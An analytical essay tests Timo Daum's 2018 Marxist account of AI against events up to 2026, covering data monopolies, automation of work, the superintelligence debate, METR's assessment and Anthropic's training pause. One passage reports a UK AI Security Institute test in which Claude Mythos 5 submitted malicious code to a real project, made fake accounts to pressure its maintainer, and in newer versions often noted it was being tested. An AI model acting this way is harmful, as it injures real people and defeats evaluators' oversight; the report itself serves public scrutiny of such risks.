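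Daum's account of AI products has held up better. He wrote in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, that chatbots were becoming mature enough for the mass market. He also cited Andrew Ng's comparison of AI to electricity, as a basic technology with many applications. This comparison now looks like a better description of AI than Langley's.

### Data and monopoly

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Daum thought DeepMind's expertise and Google's data, the largest collection in the world, made the alliance unbeatable. He repeated the view that rivals would be unable to catch up for years. He reasoned that learning algorithms improve as they get more data, so the company with the most data should stay ahead.

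Rivals did catch up, and Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field in December 2026, though Google's models are still among the strongest. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI began as a data platform, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, didn't exist when Daum was writing.

One reason is that any number of companies can copy the same web page, whereas only one can smelt a given tonne of iron ore, the raw material to which Daum compares data. OpenAI trained its early language models largely on text from the public web, so it didn't need Google's search records. Google's knowledge was also less private than Daum assumed. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI then used for its GPT models. DeepMind also showed that year that a large collection of human data was sometimes unnecessary, when AlphaGo Zero, starting with only the rules, became stronger than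 AlphaGo by playing against itself.

User data may matter more again. By late 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic were training models on consumers' conversations unless users opted out, which is close to the loop Daum described.

His broader prediction, that the big digital companies of Silicon Valley and China would become the gatekeepers of AI, has held up much better. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google had both invested billions in Anthropic. Three of the five winners Daum named in 2018 therefore have a share in the newcomers' success. They also rent out the computing power AI companies need. Umbau attributes the rise of deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's models, mainly to more efficient chips and computer designs, and adds that a few companies control both the hardware and the software.

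Pasquinelli goes further and says AI tends towards monopoly because it draws on all of humanity's cooperative labour, knowledge and culture. However, if several companies could build AI from the same public material, it would be an unusual monopoly.

The cost of chips and data centres better explains why there are so few leading companies. Chinese firms have also released strong models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, which somewhat weakens the gatekeepers' control. But running such a model for many users still takes expensive hardware.

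### From predicting purchases to selling work

Daum wrote that companies used AI primarily to predict behaviour that leads to a paid transaction. This was a reasonable description of Google and Facebook in 2018, and it still fits much of their advertising business. It doesn't fit the companies that now lead in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic charge subscriptions or bill customers for the amount of text a model reads and writes. A software company that pays for Claude, for example, wants working code. Language models do generate that code by predicting what text comes next, but this is different from predicting what people will buy.

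This change simplifies part of Daum's theory. He had trouble explaining how free services profit from users who aren't employees. A company that sells access to a model has ordinary paying customers, which fits his idea of "capitalism as a service". Access is billed by the token, a fragment of text, and Pasquinelli notes the irony that workers who have to buy tokens to keep up are paying to automate part of their own work.

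### Will work run out?

In her speech at the 2018 prize ceremony, which the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung printed, Barley doubted that work would run out, both because earlier predictions had failed and because so much useful work was not being done. Instead of arguments about video cameras in underground stations, she would have liked to see ordinary people sitting there to answer questions and make passengers feel safer. They wouldn't need to be engineers. She said the money and the political will were missing.

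Later that evening, Daum said that machines were increasingly competing with people who think for a living, as they had long competed with people on the assembly line. He concluded that people should stop competing with machines for jobs and that machines should do everything they can do. He joked that he favoured full employment, but for those who are best at work.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Barley welcomed robots that help to lift patients, and Daum's rule would keep her station attendants as long as passengers wanted a person there. Who pays is a harder question. Barley said Daum supports in principle an unconditional basic income, paid by the state to everyone, but worries that capital could use it to exploit people more effectively. For example, if the state paid everyone €800 a month, an employer might try to cut a wage of €1,800 to €1,000.

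Some economic theory supports Barley's historical argument. Pasquinelli cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who distinguish three effects of new technology. Machines displace workers from some tasks, they lower costs and so increase demand, and they create new tasks that need new skills. In earlier industrial revolutions, the second and third effects eventually made up for the first. But the new tasks went to people because the machines couldn't do them. A power loom could not keep accounts or repair other looms. "Learned idiots" would also leave the new tasks to people, so Daum's description of AI in 2018 supported Barley's side of the argument. General-purpose models can do many of the new tasks too, so past industrial revolutions are a weaker guide now than they were when she spoke.

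## Superintelligence, the singularity and the debate about AI risk

If AI models can take over new kinds of work as well as old ones, they can also take over AI research. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can. It would therefore be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers called the result the singularity, a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee the future any more.

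Suppose researchers need 12 months to double the abilities of their best system, and each doubling halves the time they need for the next one. The doublings then take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. These times never add up to more than 24 months, so on paper there would be infinitely many doublings within two years. In practice, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress long before then. If the problems get harder as fast as the researchers get better, each doubling keeps taking 12 months, so progress is fast but there is no singularity.

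People who worry about superintelligence mostly fear that it would pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and that nobody could stop it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, describe a concern that power-seeking systems could take control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole. They note that experts disagree sharply about whether AI could escape human control.

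### What Daum wrote before ChatGPT

In his 2018 paper on AI, Daum doesn't mention superintelligence, the singularity or human extinction. These ideas were already well known. Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014, and Ray Kurzweil, who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, had worked at Google since 2012.

Daum's writing suggests that he saw little reason to discuss these topics. He regarded the AI systems of his day as "learned idiots", and he cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thought that AI had moved from an age of discovery to one of implementation. If the big discoveries are over and companies only have to apply them, superintelligence can't be close. Lee's judgement has aged badly, since much of what AI can do in 2026 depends on discoveries made after 2018.

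Daum's chapter in *Marx and the Robots* is titled "Artificial Intelligence as the Latest Machine of Digital Capitalism – For Now" (Pluto Press, 2022). The title places AI in a series of machines, with another to follow, whereas Good expected the series to end. However, a title is weak evidence of Daum's view of the singularity.

Any view of today's extinction warnings drawn from these texts is therefore an inference, though an easy one to make. Daum thinks that stories spread in Silicon Valley when they serve capital, even if the people telling them are sincere, and a story about all-powerful AI seems likely to serve it. Other writers on the German left have made this argument explicitly.

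### Do extinction warnings sell AI?

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In May, company heads including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis joined many researchers in signing a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Wildcat's *Capitalist intelligence?* (2023), an article in a radical-left German magazine, dismisses the letter as a publicity stunt for the whole industry and the statement as about the most obscene advertising imaginable. Elon Musk, for example, signed the letter in the same month he founded his own AI company.

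In *Mythos der Maschine?* (PROKLA, 2024), Heiland, Schütt and colleagues make a similar case. They describe apocalyptic talk as criti-hype and as a sales pitch that attracts capital by making the technology look all-powerful. They also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime.

Put baldly, the argument goes like this:

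1. Talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful, raises the value of AI companies and draws attention away from present harms.
2. It spreads because it has these effects.
3. Therefore it doesn't describe the technology.

Neither Wildcat nor Heiland and colleagues put it so bluntly, and both also give technical reasons for doubting AI. But the blunt version is common enough to be worth examining.

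The first premise is partly true. A machine powerful enough to end the world could presumably also do profitable work, so warnings about it may attract investors. But warning that a product could kill people is still an odd way to sell it, and tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes kill. Some of the best-known people to give these warnings also had little to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Wildcat has a better case against the company heads. Altman and Hassabis signed the May statement, which required nothing specific of them, but not the March letter, which would have required them to stop training.

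The claim about attention is weaker. The harms that Heiland and colleagues have in mind include badly paid clickworkers who sort pornographic images for training data, welfare systems that discriminate against the poor, and rising electricity use. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party and unsympathetic to Marxism, similarly complains that amid the talk of doom and utopia nobody asks about tech monopolies. But Heiland and colleagues also cite a 2021 analysis of important machine-learning papers, only 1 per cent of which dealt with possible negative effects. That neglect came before the extinction warnings of 2023, so the warnings can't have caused it.

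Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim more directly in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured only individuals' worries, so existential risk could still take up limited time that newspapers and parliaments would otherwise spend on immediate harms.

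On the second premise, commercial interest may explain how loudly companies repeat the idea, but it doesn't explain where the idea came from. Norbert Wiener, the source of Daum's story about the whalers, had no AI company, yet he warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they want.

Frightening forecasts about robots can also be useful to employers who don't sell AI, even if the robots don't exist. Graham-Leigh, who reviewed *Marx and the Robots* for the socialist website Counterfire, suggests that workers who expect robots to replace them are less likely to refuse when management wants them to wear a tracking device.

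Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Daum's paper contains a good example of why a company's interest in a claim is weak evidence about whether the claim is true. He reported that Waymo, Google's sister company, had begun the commercial use of fully autonomous driving in December 2018. That claim served Waymo's interests and was premature, because the cars still had safety drivers at the wheel. But in October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

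Denying AI risk can be just as useful to capital as warning about it. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. If warnings and reassurances both help AI companies, we can't tell which is false from the fact that it helps them.

It does follow, more weakly, that one should discount what people with a stake in the matter say. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a singularity has begun. Suppose also that Altman would certainly announce it if it had, and that there is a two-in-three chance he would announce it even if it hadn't. His announcement should raise the estimate to about 14 per cent. If he would announce it either way, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. It should fall only if he were less likely to announce a singularity that had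 begun than one that hadn't, and nobody has given a reason to think that.

### Altman, METR and the UK test

In July 2026, ahead of a planned share sale, Altman said, "We are now in the singularity." The remark adds very little, since he had already written in June 2025 that the takeoff had started. It is also a strange thing to tell investors, because they are betting on future profits and the singularity implies that nobody can foresee the future. Andreas Dengel, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, objects to turning the singularity into a business matter. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, he also points out that OpenAI is among the companies pushing AI forward most aggressively.

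Better evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

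METR also found that Anthropic had understated this acceleration in its August risk report, the opposite of what one would expect from a company that exaggerates to raise its value. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so the company may have had a reason to play it down. In a filing for its share sale on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company can therefore have reason to exaggerate in one document and understate in another, so discounting all its claims by the same amount isn't enough.

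A singularity would require each speed-up to bring on the next one sooner. A comparison of two periods can show that speed has doubled, but not that this is happening. Outsiders can't check much either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. This may be a good reason, but it leaves a private owner to decide what the public learns about a risk to the public, which is the kind of complaint Daum makes.

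In October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does not sell AI, reported on a July test in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had internet access and no cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although it often said attacking would be harmful when they asked it separately.

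This test challenges the view that misbehaving AI is only a marketing story. It gives only limited support to predictions of human extinction, since a human criminal could have done the same things. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were in a test, so it isn't clear how much better they would behave outside one. The test also makes it harder to separate present harms from future risks, because the maintainer was a real person in 2026.

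### A singularity for capital

Some Marxists have taken human-level AI seriously for years. *Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019) did so in the same year that Daum published his book on AI. In an interview that August (DigiLabour, *Dyer-Witheford*), Dyer-Witheford called much of the left complacent. He granted that the view of AI as mostly hype held a lot of truth, and that human-level AI was still science fiction, but he doubted that this view would be adequate in the long term. He feared that companies seeking efficiency would end up creating a successor species that makes humans obsolete. He said that those who hope AI will free people from capital should consider that it may instead free capital from people.

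This would change the theory of profit too. According to Graham-Leigh's summary, Elena Louise Lange, another contributor to *Marx and the Robots*, holds that robots can't produce surplus value because they don't work for a wage and don't have to support themselves. Daum's idea that capitalism would abolish itself by automating fully depends on the same assumption. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of *Inhuman Power*, describes an alternative in which machines acquire the perception and cognition that only people have had so far, stop being mere equipment and could generate surplus value themselves. Capitalism would then survive full automation, but without human workers.

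Lange's position seems closer to Marx's own, but who is right hardly matters to the question of risk. People who have lost their jobs and bargaining power are just as badly off whether or not the owners' gains technically count as surplus value.

Wildcat was much more dismissive of the technology. The 2023 article describes chatbots as programs that string words together without reference to their meaning. It adds that they can't, by definition, justify their results, and that they get dumber over time, partly because they train on each other's output. Three years later, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis included a justification that a computer could check step by step. Wildcat was wrong about the technology, though it may well have been right about Musk's motives, which were little guide to what the models could do.

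Dyer-Witheford's caution has held up better. A claim about the long term is of course also harder to refute.

### Why a worried owner may keep going

Daum's economics arguably supports people who worry about AI more than those who dismiss the worry. He sees owners as driven by competition, the same pressure that leads many researchers to fear an AI race. Suppose two companies could each spend six months testing a new model. If both do, they share the market as before, but if only one does, the other takes its customers. Each is therefore tempted to skip the tests, even if both owners fear what they are building and would gladly test if the other did too. Dyer-Witheford calls this pressure "competitive automatism".

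In 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley was imagining its own kind of capitalism when it imagined superintelligence. Musk had described an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields, and Chiang replied that companies already behave this way. He meant this as a reason to worry about companies instead of AI. But if companies are hard to control and are also building machines that may be hard to control, there is reason to worry about both.

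The AI race is also partly a story. According to Heiland and colleagues, governments present AI as inevitable in their national strategies, and talk of a race between the United States and China shapes policy in other countries too. Such talk gives companies an excuse to develop AI faster. It can also be self-fulfilling, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race.

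A decision by Anthropic tested how much freedom an owner has. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Because a delay costs money, it is better evidence of real concern than a signature on a statement. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and a reputation for caution is financially valuable, particularly to a company preparing to sell shares, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay was a net cost.

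Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This fits Daum's view of Zuckerberg well. A chief executive can act on a worry, sincerely or not, but it makes almost no difference as long as the other companies carry on. Daum's view explains less well why Anthropic paused at all, unless the pause was advertising.

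### A public CERN for AI

Daum ends his 2018 paper by proposing a "CERN for AI". Others had already called for one, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, as a European project to keep up with the United States and China. Daum instead wants a public and transparent research institution, free of private capitalist interests, that would open the world's data collections and digital platforms to everyone. It would also be a place for people to debate what data and algorithms are for. He says that more competition and transparency are not enough, and that the left has to ask who owns AI.

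Such an institution would probably reduce the harms caused by the business model. A public laboratory doesn't need to keep people scrolling or sell their profiles to advertisers. It could also delay a training run without answering to shareholders, and publish more of the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted. CERN's founding convention requires the laboratory to make its results generally available and rules out work for military purposes, a rule that might be the most valuable one to copy.

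The effect on the race is more doubtful. CERN has no commercial rivals because there is no market for its discoveries. A public AI laboratory would work alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the European version that Daum mentions would be designed to compete with them. It would also need far more money than CERN, which spends well under $2 billion a year. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. To end the race, public laboratories would have to replace the private ones, in China as well as in the West, and the governments behind them would have to agree not to race each other. Daum's demand for common ownership points towards replacing private laboratories but doesn't deal with competition between governments.

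Public ownership also does not make a model do what people want. Claude Mythos 5 would presumably have submitted the same malicious code if a ministry had trained it by the same methods. Openness could even increase some risks. Daum would like to organise the world's knowledge like a public library, but if this included powerful models that anyone could download, criminals could use them too.

Dyer-Witheford, speaking for himself and not necessarily for his co-authors, has a more basic doubt. He thinks a socialist society committed to unlimited growth would keep extending its use of AI and could make people obsolete in its own way. He wants rich economies to slow down and rely less on AI, whereas Daum wants machines to do every task they can. Under common ownership everyone might share the proceeds, but they would still depend on machines for almost everything, which is what people who fear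 losing control of AI most want to avoid.
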